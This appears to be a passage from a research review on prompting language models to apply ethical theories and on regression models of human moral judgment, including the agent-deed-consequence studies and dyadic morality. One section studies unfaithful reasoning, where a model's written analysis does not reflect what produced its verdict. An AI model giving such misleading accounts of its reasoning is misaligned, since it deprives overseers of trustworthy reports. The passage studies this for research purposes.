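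A change in verdicts alone does not show that a model is following a theory. Llama 2, a much smaller model, identified 6% of the unreasonable justice cases with the plain prompt and 92% with the justice prompt. But its accuracy fell from 53% to 50%, because it had switched from labeling nearly every case reasonable to labeling nearly every case unreasonable.

*Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2025) ran a harder test, giving three OpenAI models 41 dilemmas, mostly variations on the trolley problem, and recording 65,575 decisions. The deontological instruction did not use the word "deontological". It called human dignity an absolute principle, ruled out treating people as mere means and declared the number of lives saved irrelevant. The utilitarian instruction told the models to save as many lives as possible. A third instruction let them weigh dignity against other considerations.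 The table gives the percentage of decisions that sacrificed the smaller number of people.

| Model | No instruction | Deontological | Balancing | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.1 | 70.2 | 88.9 | 87.1 |
| o3-mini | 75.8 | 13.4 | 72.6 | 81.8 |

GPT-4 mostly did not follow the deontological instruction, but o3-mini, a newer model trained to reason before answering, did. Surprisingly, GPT-4's answers most favored sacrificing people when the instruction began with dignity and then permitted balancing.

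The individual cases reveal more than the averages. GPT-4 always diverted the trolley, whatever the instruction. In Transplant, it chose to kill the healthy patient in almost every run, even when told not to use anyone as a mere means. In the footbridge case, it never pushed the man when told to respect dignity, but it rarely pushed him without that instruction either. A researcher who tested only the footbridge case might have concluded that GPT-4 consistently followed deontological rules.

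It helps to measure how far the prompt moves the model from its starting point. Let a₀ be the share of cases in which the model already gives the theory's answer with a plain prompt, and a₁ the share with the theory-guided prompt. Then

uptake = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

is the share of the remaining gap that the prompt closes. If we assume that the dignity instruction forbids the sacrifice in all 41 dilemmas, which is roughly what its wording implies, uptake is 11% for GPT-4 and 82% for o3-mini. On the ETHICS sets, GPT-4's uptake was 72% for deontology, 49% for utilitarianism and 20% for justice.

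GPT-4 appears to have followed the prompted theory fairly closely in one study but not in the other. Zhou and colleagues made the model write a theory-based analysis first, whereas Engel and colleagues did not use a step-by-step prompt, which may explain part of the difference. The cases probably matter too. Few models have a strong default judgment about excuses for missing band practice, but GPT-4 had one about saving five people rather than one. GPT-4 and o3-mini are both old models now, and neither result should be assumed to hold for newer models without testing them.

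Researchers can also mistake refusals for compliance with the prompt. GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the Bonn study, declined to choose in 69% of its decisions under the deontological instruction. Engel and colleagues counted an abstention as a decision not to sacrifice anyone, so in the pooled results a refusal looks the same as a deontological answer. Researchers should count refusals separately.

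Models also apply some theories better than others. In *MOREBENCH*, a language model checked the reasoning of 14 models against the experts' criteria. Average scores out of 100 were 65.9 for Kantian deontology, 64.8 for act utilitarianism and 58.0 for virtue ethics. Scores on virtue ethics ranged from 27.9 to 74.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lowest, which may be partly an artefact, since developers of closed models tend to release only summaries of the reasoning. The gap between theories is still a problem for the comparison, because if a virtue ethics prompt predicts people's judgments worse than a utilitarian one, the reason may simply be that the models are worse at virtue ethics.

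The experts in *MOREBENCH* had to reason only within their assigned theory, whatever they believed. Researchers could validate a prompt more directly in the same way, by asking people who know a theory to rate each case as, say, a utilitarian or a deontologist would, then comparing the model's theory-guided verdicts with those ratings. If the raters can't agree on what the theory implies, the case can't be used to check the model. These ratings have to stay separate from the moral acceptability judgments the study is trying to predict, because a convinced Kantian could rate the $30 request as a utilitarian would and still think the utilitarian answer absurd.

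### The theories models use unprompted

Models' answers lean towards one theory or another even when the prompt names none. Samway and colleagues gave a range of models 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes. A language model then sorted the models' stated reasons into eight consequentialist types, such as saving the most lives, and eight deontological types, such as treating everyone equally. Their score is the consequentialist share minus the deontological share, so zero means an even split.

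The reasons leaned towards deontology when the two groups in the car's path were the same size and towards consequentialism when one group was larger. This contrast was sharper in more capable models. Reasons written before the choice averaged 0.05, which is close to an even split, although Samway and colleagues describe them as mainly deontological. Explanations written after the choice averaged 0.23. Reasons were classified only as deontological or consequentialist, so virtue ethics could not have been detected.

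More recent models show a similar pattern. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 scenarios and had them label their own ethical framework from a list of six. At least 75% of the labels were "utilitarian" or "deontological". Gemini 3 Flash chose "utilitarian" about 59% of the time, while GPT-5.5 had the highest share of "deontological" labels, at 41% to 45%. Madur wrote the scenarios alone and had no panel of ethicists check them, so the exact shares mean little outside this set.

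Because of these leanings, a small gain over the plain prompt is poor evidence against a theory. If a utilitarian prompt barely changes a model's answers, the prompt might be weak, or the answers might already have favored saving more lives.

When Madur put each scenario to a model three times under the same settings, the yes-or-no verdict varied on at most 7 of the 100 scenarios, but the framework label varied on 4 to 22. Every model gave the same verdict on both versions of a reworded scenario in at least nine of ten pairs. Zhou and colleagues swapped the order of the answer options and changed the brackets in their justice prompt, and GPT-4's accuracy changed by only a point or two. They say that rewording also hardly affected GPT-4 in early trials, but they give no figures for different statements of the same theory. That variation matters most here because definitions of utilitarianism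 alone can differ so much.

### Does the written analysis drive the verdict?

A theory-guided prompt is meant to make the model reason from the theory to a verdict. But a model can write a competent utilitarian analysis and then give the answer it would have given anyway. Researchers call written reasoning unfaithful when it does not reflect what produced the answer.

In two published examples, the verdict matched the label even though the printed reasoning did not fit the prompt. In one, from Chakraborty and colleagues, a politician must decide whether to keep a campaign promise that would harm the public. The prompt called for care ethics, but the response used deontology and ethical pluralism instead. In the ghost-hunting pair, the printed utilitarian analysis is about a husband who breaks a shared routine, but the case involves no husband. The paper may have included the wrong text, but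 a test that scored only verdicts would have counted the response as a success.

Models seem to decide differently when they write out their reasoning first. On a scale from 0 to 1 for choosing the larger group, the models in Samway and colleagues averaged 0.79 when they reasoned before deciding and 0.64 when they decided first. The reasons they wrote beforehand also correlated more strongly with their choices than later explanations did. Samway and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish causation. The act of writing might affect the decision even if the content of the reasons doesn't.

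Madur compared each model with its deliberation switched on and off (or, for one model, turned down to a minimum). The verdict changed on 1% to 9% of scenarios and the framework label on 9% to 19%. For all five models, the stated theory changed more often than the verdict. The models' response form listed the verdict before the label, so the label looks more like a description added afterwards than a cause. The average amount of thinking ranged from 33 word fragments per answer for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 for Qwen3.5, which makes the models hard to compare with each other.

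The most direct way to test whether the verdict depends on the analysis is to edit the analysis and ask for the verdict again. For example, a researcher could take the model's deontological analysis of the bill and change "she promised to pay half" to "she promised to pay only for the days she was home". If the verdict stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the analysis. If the model's deliberation is hidden, the researcher can edit the case instead. Under a deontological prompt, changing what the flatmates agreed should affect the verdict much more than changing her bank balance. Under a utilitarian prompt, roughly the reverse should be true.

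### A procedure for writing and validating a prompt

1. Choose one version of the theory and write down its test of rightness in words that its defenders would accept. For utilitarianism this has to include everyone affected and the alternatives.
2. Turn the test into questions about the case. Tell the model what to do when a fact is missing, and ask for the theory's verdict on the same scale that the human raters used.
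3. Collect validation cases that will play no part in the final comparison. Include cases where the theory conflicts with its rivals and with the model's usual answer, and pairs that differ in a single fact that matters to the theory.
4. Have at least two people who know the theory judge these cases from within it, without seeing the model's answers. Keep the cases on which they agree.
5. Run a plain prompt, a prompt that asks for analysis without a theory, and the theory-guided prompt. Calculate uptake for the last two and count refusals separately.
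6. Edit some of the analyses, or the facts behind them, and check that the verdicts move as the theory says they should.
7. Try two or three other wordings of the same theory, choose between them on the validation cases alone, and fix the prompt before looking at how well it matches ordinary people's judgments. Repeat the checks for every new model.

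## Turning ethical theories into measured variables

Prompting a language model to use an ethical theory tests that theory only if the model applies it. Researchers can avoid relying on this by scoring each case on the factors that matter in each theory, then using regression to estimate how much weight each factor should get in predicting people's ratings.

### Agent, deed and consequence

In the ADC model, which Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine proposed in 2014, people evaluate the agent, the deed and the consequence quickly and mostly unconsciously, then combine the results into one judgment. Dubljević and Racine link the agent component, which includes intentions as well as character, to virtue ethics, the deed to deontology and the consequence to consequentialism. They think all three theories appeal to people because each describes part of how they already judge.

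In most experiments on the model, each component is either good (1) or bad (0). The full equation is

rating = b₀ + b₁A + b₂D + b₃C + b₄AD + b₅AC + b₆DC + b₇ADC + error.

Here b₀ is the expected rating when the agent, deed and consequence are all bad, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ are what a good agent, deed or consequence adds on its own. The remaining terms are interactions. AD equals 1 only when the agent and the deed are both good, so a positive b₄ means a good deed raises the rating more when a good agent does it. Dropping the interactions leaves a weighted sum.

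The model predicts that each good component raises the rating, but it doesn't predict by how much.

### The syphilis case

Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018) ran the first direct test in *Deciphering moral intuition*. They wrote seven stories and kept two, dropping the rest because they were implausible or confusing, or because changing a component didn't reliably change how people rated it.

In one of the two scenarios, a man steps on a bloody needle and his doctor suspects syphilis. The man has been either loyal to his wife or cheating on her. He either tells her about the doctor's suspicion or lies. Two weeks later he learns either that he is healthy, or that he is ill and his wife has the first symptoms. These three variations combine to make eight versions.

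In experiment 1, 525 people recruited through Mechanical Turk read all eight in random order. After each one they answered the question "how morally acceptable is what the man did in this situation?" on a scale from 1 to 10, once for themselves and once for society. The two answers correlated at 0.94, so the researchers averaged them. Without interactions, the fitted equation was

rating = 1.742 + 1.858A + 4.442D + 0.548C.

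A loyal husband who lies and turns out to be healthy scores 1.742 + 1.858 + 0.548 = 4.15. An unfaithful husband who tells the truth, with a bad outcome, scores 1.742 + 4.442 = 6.18, about two points higher, although two of his three components are bad. Dubljević and Racine had given the first husband's combination, a good agent with a bad deed and a good consequence, as an example that leads to a positive judgment, but its score is below the scale's midpoint of 5.5.

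The coefficients also show how much of the variation in ratings goes with each component. Each component is good in half the versions, independently of the other two, so the variance it accounts for is its squared coefficient divided by four. The fours cancel when we compare components, and the deed's share is

4.442² / (1.858² + 4.442² + 0.548²) = 19.73 / 23.48 ≈ 0.84.

The deed therefore carries about 84% of the variance that the three explain, the agent about 15% and the consequence about 1%.

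These are shares of the explained variance, which is about 46% of the total variance in individual ratings. Most of the rest comes from people rating the same version differently. The weighted sum predicts average ratings far better than individual ones, accounting for about 98% of the variation among the eight averages implied by the full equation. A researcher who wants to predict the typical answer to this story therefore hardly needs the interactions.

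The interactions still show that people weigh honesty differently depending on the husband's loyalty. When the outcome was bad, telling the truth added 4.0 points for an unfaithful husband and 5.2 for a loyal one. Some people in the pretest interviews reasoned that a lie casts doubt on a man's loyalty, because he may have been loyal only for lack of a chance to cheat. The raters' age, sex, education and social status made no detectable difference.

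### The same components with different weights

People who read all eight versions can see what the researchers are varying. In experiment 2, Dubljević and colleagues therefore gave each of 786 new participants only one version of each story. The weights for the syphilis story hardly changed, at 2.050 for the agent, 4.170 for the deed and 1.212 for the consequence.

The second story produced very different weights. A jewel thief hijacks a small plane, and a martial arts instructor on board wants either to protect innocent people or to keep the stolen jewels. He either calms the thief or cripples him with a blow to the neck. The four passengers and the pilot are then either saved or killed. The equation was

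rating = 4.560 + 0.503A + 1.455D + 2.927C.

Here the consequence accounts for 78% of the explained variance and the deed for 19%. An instructor who wants the jewels and cripples the thief, but saves everyone, scores 7.49. A well-meaning instructor who calms the thief, only for everyone to die, scores 6.52. With the syphilis weights from the same experiment, the two would score 2.33 and 7.34, reversing their order. Dubljević and colleagues suggest that consequences mattered more because the stakes were higher. That is plausible, but the stories also differ in many other ways, and one story of each kind isn't enough to isolate the effect of the stakes.

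In *Cooperative behavior in the workplace*, Sattler, Dubljević and Racine (2023) tested the model on 1,349 employed adults in Germany, drawn from a representative panel. Each read one version of a story about Alexandra, who is known as either dedicated or lazy. She prepares for a team task by reviewing the relevant documents or taking a small dose of the illegal drug speed, and her group's ideas turn out better or worse than other groups'. The deed again had the largest effect (d = 1.17), followed by the consequence (0.42) and the agent (0.16). Here d is the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation.

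The interactions are large in this story. When Alexandra took the drug, neither her dedication nor her group's success had a detectable effect on the ratings. When she read the documents, success added about 2.4 points. A good deed and a good result each raised the ratings more when the other was present, which a simple weighted sum can't represent.

Two studies of driving were intended to inform the design of self-driving cars. One of them, *Morality on the road* (2025), reports ratings from 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. In one story, a caring or abusive parent driving a child to school either stops at a yellow light or speeds up to beat the red, and the child either arrives on time or misses school after a minor accident. In the other, a man who is either compassionate or resentful towards a stray dog drives his mother's cat to the vet, and obeys or ignores a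 stop sign on the way.

Across both stories, all three components had an effect, and the deed had the largest. Together with the raters' ethical leanings, the components explained about 49% of the variance in the school story. They explained only 8% in the cat story, which was not statistically significant, perhaps because a man's feelings about a stray dog have little bearing on how people judge his driving. The researchers dropped the cat story from their later tests.

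Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, presented slightly adapted versions of both stories to 457 professional ethicists. About half read text and the others watched computer-generated video. Overall, the agent had by far the largest effect (d = 1.21), followed by the consequence (0.53). The deed had almost no effect on average (0.07) because its effect reversed between the two formats. Ethicists who watched the video rated drivers who obeyed the rules 1.66 points higher than drivers who broke them, while those who read the text rated the rule-breakers 1.37 points higher.

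Cecchini and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation for this, but suggest that readers may have seen the violations as minor or justified. The result is puzzling because the philosophers in the 2025 study had read much the same text and favoured drivers who obeyed the rules. Until someone repeats the comparison, neither number is a reliable estimate of how much traffic rules matter to ethicists.

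In a second study, 146 students watched clips of five driving stories on a 360-degree screen. The agent again had by far the largest effect (d = 1.16), compared with about 0.3 each for the deed and the consequence. The researchers left out the versions in which all three components were good or all three were bad. Because components reinforce one another most in those versions, the study provides less evidence about interactions than the earlier ones do. The students also found the drivers' conduct more acceptable personally (5.69 on average) than for society (5.18), whereas the two answers had been nearly interchangeable in the syphilis study.

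The table shows how many points a good component added compared with a bad one, averaged over the other components. All the studies used a 10-point scale.

| Study | Case | Raters | Agent | Deed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubljević and colleagues, experiment 1 | Syphilis | 525 online workers | 1.9 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| Dubljević and colleagues, experiment 2 | Airplane | 786 online workers | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
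| Sattler and colleagues | Workplace | 1,349 German employees | 0.5 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| *Morality on the road* | Driving, text | 274 philosophers | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Cecchini and colleagues, study 1 | Driving, text | 231 ethicists | 1.1 | −1.4 | 2.0 |
| Cecchini and colleagues, study 1 | Driving, video | 226 ethicists | 3.7 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Cecchini and colleagues, study 2 | Driving, immersive video (personal ratings) | 146 students | 3.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

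Each component ranks first in at least one row. The model's basic prediction, that good components raise ratings, holds in every cell but one. But nobody could have worked out the weights for the airplane or the video from the syphilis results, and a ranking of the three theories based on one row applies only to that story and format.

### Does a person's own theory change the weights?

If the deed coefficient measures deontological thinking, it should be larger among people who lean towards deontology. To test this, Dubljević and colleagues developed a questionnaire, the Preferences for Precepts Implied in Moral Theories (PPIMT). People rate from 1 to 7 how important it is to them, when judging a situation, whether those involved "have good or bad motives", "respect or do not respect certain duties" or "cause happiness or suffering". The original version has 15 items, five for each theory.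 Among philosophers, scores for each theory correlated between 0.40 and 0.48 with how strongly they identified with that theory, so the scale captures only part of people's theoretical commitments.

Experiment 2 tested whether the three preferences changed the effects of the three components in the two stories, for a total of 18 possible interactions. Three were statistically significant, when about one would be expected by chance. The strongest and most natural was between consequentialist preference and outcome in the airplane story, where a good outcome added about 2.0 points for people one standard deviation below average in that preference and 3.9 for those one standard deviation above. People who cared more about virtue reacted more strongly to the husband's character in the syphilis story.

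The third result went against the theory, because people with stronger deontological preferences gave more weight to whether the passengers survived. Dubljević and colleagues suggest that a principle of ignoring consequences may draw attention to them, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result.

Neither driving paper found that the ethical theory people endorsed changed the weights. People who endorse different theories might share the same intuitions about everyday driving, which is the interpretation in both papers. In Cecchini and colleagues' student sample, a Bayesian comparison favoured the model without an effect of theory on the weights by about 63 to 1. Students classed as deontologists even rated rule-breaking slightly higher than rule-following.

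The measurements are a reason for caution, though. *Morality on the road* used an algorithm to sort its philosophers into three groups by their PPIMT answers. The "virtue ethics" group, 58% of the sample, scored higher on the deontology items than the "deontology" group did, and higher on the utilitarian items than the "utilitarianism" group. Its members seem to have agreed with nearly everything. In the 2026 study, the questionnaire's intended three-part structure fitted the ethicists' answers poorly. People with different theories may weigh components differently in ways these groupings can't show.

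The theories may also have similar implications for most of these stories. Few utilitarians would defend speeding up at a yellow light to get a child to school, so they have no reason to disagree with deontologists about it. The airplane result suggests that theoretical commitments matter more when lives are at stake. In everyday cases, knowing which theory a rater prefers seems to improve predictions very little, and the coefficients seem to reflect common habits of judgment more than the theories people hold.

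### What the coefficients measure

The 84% figure doesn't show that deontology predicts judgments of the syphilis case well and utilitarianism predicts them badly. A utilitarian verdict depends on what else the man could have done, not only on whether the outcome was good. Whether the needle had infected him was settled before he spoke to his wife. Telling her the truth lets her take precautions and get tested, while lying puts her at risk. A utilitarian would probably favour honesty in all eight versions, as would a deontologist who forbids lying and a virtue ethicist who values truthfulness. The 84% can therefore be attributed to telling the truth, but not to any one theory. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin's objection to the ETHICS dataset, that different theories can give the same answers, applies here too.

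The other components are just as hard to assign. Adultery reveals a man's character, but it also breaks a promise. The abusive parent in the school story has done something terrible before reaching the traffic light, and people who rate "what the man did" may count that too. In the airplane story, the supposedly bad deed is using force against an armed hijacker, which many deontologists would permit.

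A researcher who wanted to test the theories themselves would score each case by what each theory implies. For example, the utilitarian score could be 1 if the act was the best available for everyone affected and 0 if not. The utilitarian and deontological scores would be identical for the syphilis story, so separating their effects by regression would require cases where the theories disagree, such as a lie that does more good than the truth.

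Judging an act by an outcome that the agent couldn't foresee also brings in moral luck, the influence of chance on how much blame people assign. The same lie scores about half a point higher if the blood test comes back clean. A utilitarian who judges acts by their expected consequences would rate both lies the same. *Morality on the road* acknowledges the problem and adds that a bad outcome may also make people think worse of the driver, so the agent and consequence components may not be separate in the rater's mind. In the workplace study, the fitted equation gives a dedicated Alexandra who reads the documents 7.5 if her group does well and only 5.1 if it does badly. No familiar ethical theory would rate reading documents as only half acceptable, so some people answering the moral acceptability question were probably expressing a more general approval or disapproval of how things went.

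The fitted weights themselves don't come from any ethical theory. They come from the ratings, which makes the weighted sum a descriptive model even if every variable in it has a philosophical pedigree. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty also combine theories in weighted sums, but they get the weights elsewhere. In the formal version in *Accounting for Context* (2026), each theory t gives an action a a score t(a), and the credence c(t) is the weight placed on that theory. The credences add up to 1. A simple way to combine the theories is to calculate

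Σ c(t) × t(a)

for each available action and choose the action with the highest total. The result is advice about what to do when unsure which theory is right, and people's disagreement with it doesn't show that the weights are wrong. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* gave utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics equal weight, partly because a survey of philosophers had found roughly equal support for the three families of theories. It first put their scores on a common scale so that none would dominate just by using larger numbers. Equal weights applied to the ADC components would put the loyal liar with the good outcome ahead of the honest adulterer with the bad one. Someone who used them as a guide to right action could say that the 525 raters were mistaken, but as a prediction of those ratings they simply fail.

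The full equation used to test the ADC model has eight coefficients, and each story has eight versions, so the equation can reproduce any eight average ratings exactly. A good fit is therefore no evidence for the model. The evidence comes from the main effects, which are usually positive, but many psychological theories would predict that.

A simple sum can also fit well and still misdescribe how people combine information. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, cite experiments from the 1970s in which a person's worst deed dominated the overall judgment and good deeds only partly made up for it. They then repeatedly asked ten language models which of two people was morally better and turned the choices into ratings like those of chess players. The sum of the ratings of two acts explained 73% of the variance in the ratings of people who had done both.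 Yet all ten models rated people with one extremely virtuous act and one minor wrong above people with two small good acts, even though the sums were nearly equal. These are models' judgments of people, so they are only indirect evidence about how humans judge a single act, but they show that a high percentage of explained variance doesn't establish that the scores are added together.

### Language models as scorers

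In the ADC experiments, the researchers decided in advance which components were good or bad. Anecdotes on Reddit come without such labels, and paying people to score thousands of them would be expensive. A language model could do it instead, with a separate question for each component:

- **Agent:** Leaving this act aside, what does the text show about the person's character and intentions?
- **Deed:** Leaving aside who did it and how it turned out, did the act keep or break a duty, promise or rule?
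- **Consequence:** How did things turn out for everyone affected?

The model would answer each question on a scale from −2 to +2, or reply that the text doesn't contain the answer. The researcher would ideally ask each question in a new conversation, so that the score for a bad outcome can't affect the score for character. Suppose that, in an account of the internet bill, the man has often covered his flatmate's share, she agreed to pay half, and she paid without complaint. The scores might be +1, +1 and 0, respectively. A separate group of people would score some of the same cases as a check on the model. The researcher would then fit the weights to human acceptability ratings and test the equation on held-out cases.

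No study appears to have scored cases on the ADC components and compared the results with human ratings. Supporters of the model have proposed ways to make it usable by machines, including a version in deontic logic, a formal language for obligations and permissions, but a person or machine would still have to score the cases.

*Towards Theory-based Moral AI* used a separate model to score actions for each theory. Its virtue model picked the word that best fit the action from 695 character words, such as "honest", and scored the action by how positive or negative that word was. Its deontology model estimated whether the action was permissible for someone who says "I am a human", a very general role from which to derive duties.

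*Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment* (Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine, 2024) is the closest test of the whole procedure, but it used different variables. It covered 148 scenarios about breaking rules, such as jumping a queue or cannonballing into a pool next to a children's art class. The variables were features that earlier psychological studies had found to matter in these cases, such as whether the splash will ruin the art and how badly the child needs to jump. GPT-4 scored each feature, and a regression used the scores to predict the share of people who would find the act acceptable.

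Using a regression on GPT-4's feature scores predicted yes-or-no verdicts only slightly better than asking GPT-4 directly. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 84.3 out of 100 compared with 83.2. The advantage was much larger for predicting how many people would accept the act, with an average error of 10 percentage points compared with 29. Some of that gain probably came from fitting the regression to human judgments, which Kwon and colleagues did not do for plain GPT-4. When people scored the features instead of GPT-4, F1 rose to 88.3 and the error fell to 8 points.

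In another version of the test, GPT-4 chose its own features and scored 83.6, almost as high as with the psychologists' list. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) also uses a language model to extract features from the cases, and learns the moral contexts from human data.

People made better scorers partly because GPT-4 was, in Kwon and colleagues' phrase, "too accurate". It estimated the cost of repairing damaged property nearly correctly, while people often overestimated it. People's moral judgments presumably depend on what they think the damage costs, so the more accurate estimates led to worse predictions. Researchers should therefore ask a scorer for the ADC components how most readers would see the agent, deed and consequence, and check its answers against readers' own scores.

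In everyday stories, character, act and result tend to be correlated, a problem the experiments avoided by design. Dubljević and colleagues had the loyal and the unfaithful husband lie equally often, but in real anecdotes unkind people more often break promises, and things more often end badly when they do. If the three scores rise and fall together, many different sets of weights will fit the ratings almost equally well. The equation might still predict new cases of the same kind, but its coefficients would no longer show whether people were responding to the person, the act or the result. Many anecdotes also contain very little information about character, which makes the problem worse. Kwon and colleagues replaced missing scores with the average. This is reasonable for prediction, but it treats a stranger as having average character, and readers may not do the same, especially if they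 know only that he lied to his wife.

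## Building the psychological models to compare with

The ADC model is one of several psychological accounts that researchers could compare with ethical theories. Others start from perceived harm, the purpose of a rule, people's sensitivity to consequences and norms, or lists of factors that have changed judgments in experiments. These accounts need different information about a case, and not all of them can predict how people will judge a new one.

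### Perceived harm

*The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2018) uses a made-up verb to show that people can condemn an act without knowing what it was, as long as they see someone deliberately hurting someone vulnerable. People who read "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried" judge that the man did something immoral, even though "gish" isn't a word.

According to the theory of dyadic morality (TDM), how strongly people condemn an act depends on how much it violates a norm, how negative it makes them feel, and how harmful it seems. A norm violation and negative feelings together aren't enough. An adult who spits in his soup before eating it breaks a norm and disgusts the other diners, but few people would consider him immoral. Schein and Gray think this is because the act doesn't seem harmful.

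They define harm as an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable patient, meaning whoever suffers the damage. An earthquake is not harmful in this sense because no one intended it. The definition is broad because it depends on the harm people perceive. If someone believes that an act damages souls, the nation or future generations, these count as patients too. Harm also comes in degrees. People strongly condemn a chief executive who hits a two-year-old, but not a one-year-old who squashes an ant, since toddlers seem to have little capacity to plan and ants little capacity to suffer.

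Zhou and colleagues turned the three elements into a prompt with three steps. The first is to judge whether people would find the scenario unacceptable or out of line with their cultural norms, and to name the norm. The second is to identify people who may experience negative emotions. The third is to list possible physical and mental harm to individuals or society. A second version of the prompt specifies the perspective of the English-speaking community, to match the people who labelled the cases.

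The prompt simplifies TDM in two ways. TDM concerns the feelings of the person judging, but the prompt covers the feelings of anyone who might be upset. It also covers harm, but not whether anyone intended it or how vulnerable the victim is. For the flatmates' internet bill, the model's output mentioned that the absent flatmate might feel frustrated and classified the request as wrong. By that standard, nearly any request for money would count against the person asking. The prompt did well on everyday cases, but this is only partial evidence for TDM. A closer version would include questions about how deliberate the damage seems, how vulnerable the person affected seems, and how clearly the act caused the damage.

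### An equation for wrongness

Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, expresses TDM as equations. The inputs are the agent's perceived intention A, the patient's perceived vulnerability P and the perceived causal force of the act H. Vulnerability and causal force together determine the patient's suffering, and wrongness W depends on intention and suffering. In the concrete version,

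W = k(A × P × H)^α,

where k is a weight for the kind of act and α describes how sharply a community reacts. Because the inputs are multiplied, W is zero if any of them is zero. Breaking a rock isn't wrong, for example, because a rock can't suffer.

Suppose the man in the flat asks a flatmate for $30 just after she has lost her job. The scores in this example are invented and run from 0 to 1. A reader might put her vulnerability at 0.8 and the chance that he means to hurt her at 0.2. The reader might put the causal force of the request at 0.5, since her money troubles have other causes too. If k and α are both 1, W = 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08.

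The reader then learns that she skipped meals to pay him. Varshney holds that people treat suffering as evidence of intention, and uses Bayes' rule to represent this. If such an outcome has a probability of 0.6 when the person asking means to hurt and 0.2 when he doesn't, the chance that he meant it rises to

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.43.

W is now about 0.17, more than double the earlier figure, even though the request hasn't changed. Varshney supports this backward inference with a well-known experiment about a chief executive who cares only about profit. People say he harmed the environment intentionally when his programme damages it, but not that he helped it intentionally when the programme improves it.

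Two adjustments come before the final calculation. People ask whether the harm would have happened without the intention, and if so they treat it as a misfortune. They also tend to see a person as either an agent or a victim, which Varshney calls typecasting. If the man is also broke, readers may see him more as a sufferer and less as someone who means harm, which lowers A.

Varshney formalises TDM but doesn't test it or defend it against its rivals. The equation would also need revising before anyone could test it. Varshney notes that people judge a failed murder more severely than an accidental killing, but a failed murder causes little or no damage, so multiplying by H makes W close to zero. To fix this, H could include potential harm, since Schein and Gray suggest in their discussion of drunk driving that people respond to the harm that could have happened.

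The weight k raises a larger problem than α because it can differ between acts. Changing α stretches or compresses the scale without changing which of two acts comes out worse. Varshney, however, gives a higher k to acts that break a sacred taboo. If researchers can choose k separately for each kind of act, the equation can fit any judgment that harm does not explain. To test the equation, they would have to fix k in advance or estimate it from other cases.

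### Is harm enough?

There is good evidence that people connect wrongness with harm. When Schein and Gray asked people for an example of something morally wrong, over 90% named something harmful, such as murder or abuse. In a speeded task, people took about 600 milliseconds to classify murder and rape as harmful and about 850 for gossip and disrespect. Their judgments of immorality followed a similar gradient, even after the researchers controlled for how negative the acts seemed.

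The main dispute is about acts that seem wrong but harmless. In a well-known unpublished study from 2000, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues told participants about secret, consensual incest between adult siblings and assured them that it harmed no one. Participants still condemned it, and many couldn't say why. Haidt took this as a sign that some moral judgments don't depend on harm. Schein and Gray reply that the participants didn't believe the assurance. In an earlier study of consensual incest, 59% of participants identified a victim, close to the 64% who thought the act deserved punishment. When Royzman and colleagues repeated the incest experiment in 2015, participants rejected the claim that nothing bad would follow.

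Moral foundations theory is the leading alternative. It divides moral intuitions into several domains, usually care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Disgust at incest would come under sanctity. A researcher could score each case on all five and fit a weight to each score, just as with the ADC components. Judgments of the internet bill would probably depend mostly on fairness and care. Burning a flag would involve loyalty and perhaps authority.

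Schein and Gray accept these as categories of values, but compare them to musical genres, which sort songs without explaining how people hear music. They argue that conservatives moralise chastity and patriotism because they see violations as doing real damage. Womick, Kubin and Gray, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Who is a victim?* (2026), found that changing people's assumptions about who is vulnerable changed their moral evaluations. In *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, Gray and Pratt (2024) review research across cultures and similarly conclude that values vary but people share a concern with harm.

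An article published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) raises the question of whether this reduction of morality to harm is too good to be true. The worry is reasonable, because if spiritual defilement and the decline of the nation both count as harm, it is hard to think of a condemned act that no one could call harmful. People might also use "harmful" just to mean "bad".

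According to TDM, seeing harm makes an act seem wrong, and judging an act wrong makes people look for a victim. Harm and wrongness ratings could therefore correlate even if harm had no part in the original judgment. Anyone using TDM for prediction should collect harm ratings and acceptability ratings from different people. This doesn't fully remove the problem, since the harm raters will have formed their own moral opinions. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a small Qwen3 model, which rated acts as more harmful when it also condemned them more strongly. This correlation alone is weak evidence about which rating depends on the other.

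Pluralists also argue that people judge different kinds of wrongs differently. In one set of studies, learning that an act was accidental reduced condemnation of killing more than condemnation of incest, which suggested that people judge violence and sex through separate mental processes. Schein and Gray answer that people consider murder worse than incest, so an accident can remove more condemnation. To settle the matter, researchers would need to compare violent and sexual acts that people consider equally bad.

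*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) looked for moral foundations inside 14 language models. For each foundation, Yu and colleagues used short scenarios to calculate a direction in the model's internal activity, then checked it against Reddit posts that people had labelled. The foundations had largely separate directions, and pushing the activity along them shifted the models' moral outputs. Yu and colleagues take the separation as support for several moral foundations rather than a single dimension of harm.

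This is weaker evidence about people than it may seem. Writers use different words for betrayal and for impurity, so a model trained on their text would learn to tell them apart even if people condemned both because of perceived harm. The model would probably have separate directions for musical genres too. For prediction, it is more useful to test whether adding scores for loyalty, authority and sanctity to an equation that already includes perceived harm improves predictions on held-out cases. If it does, a researcher should keep those scores, whichever side is right about the underlying psychology.

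### Deciding when to break a rule

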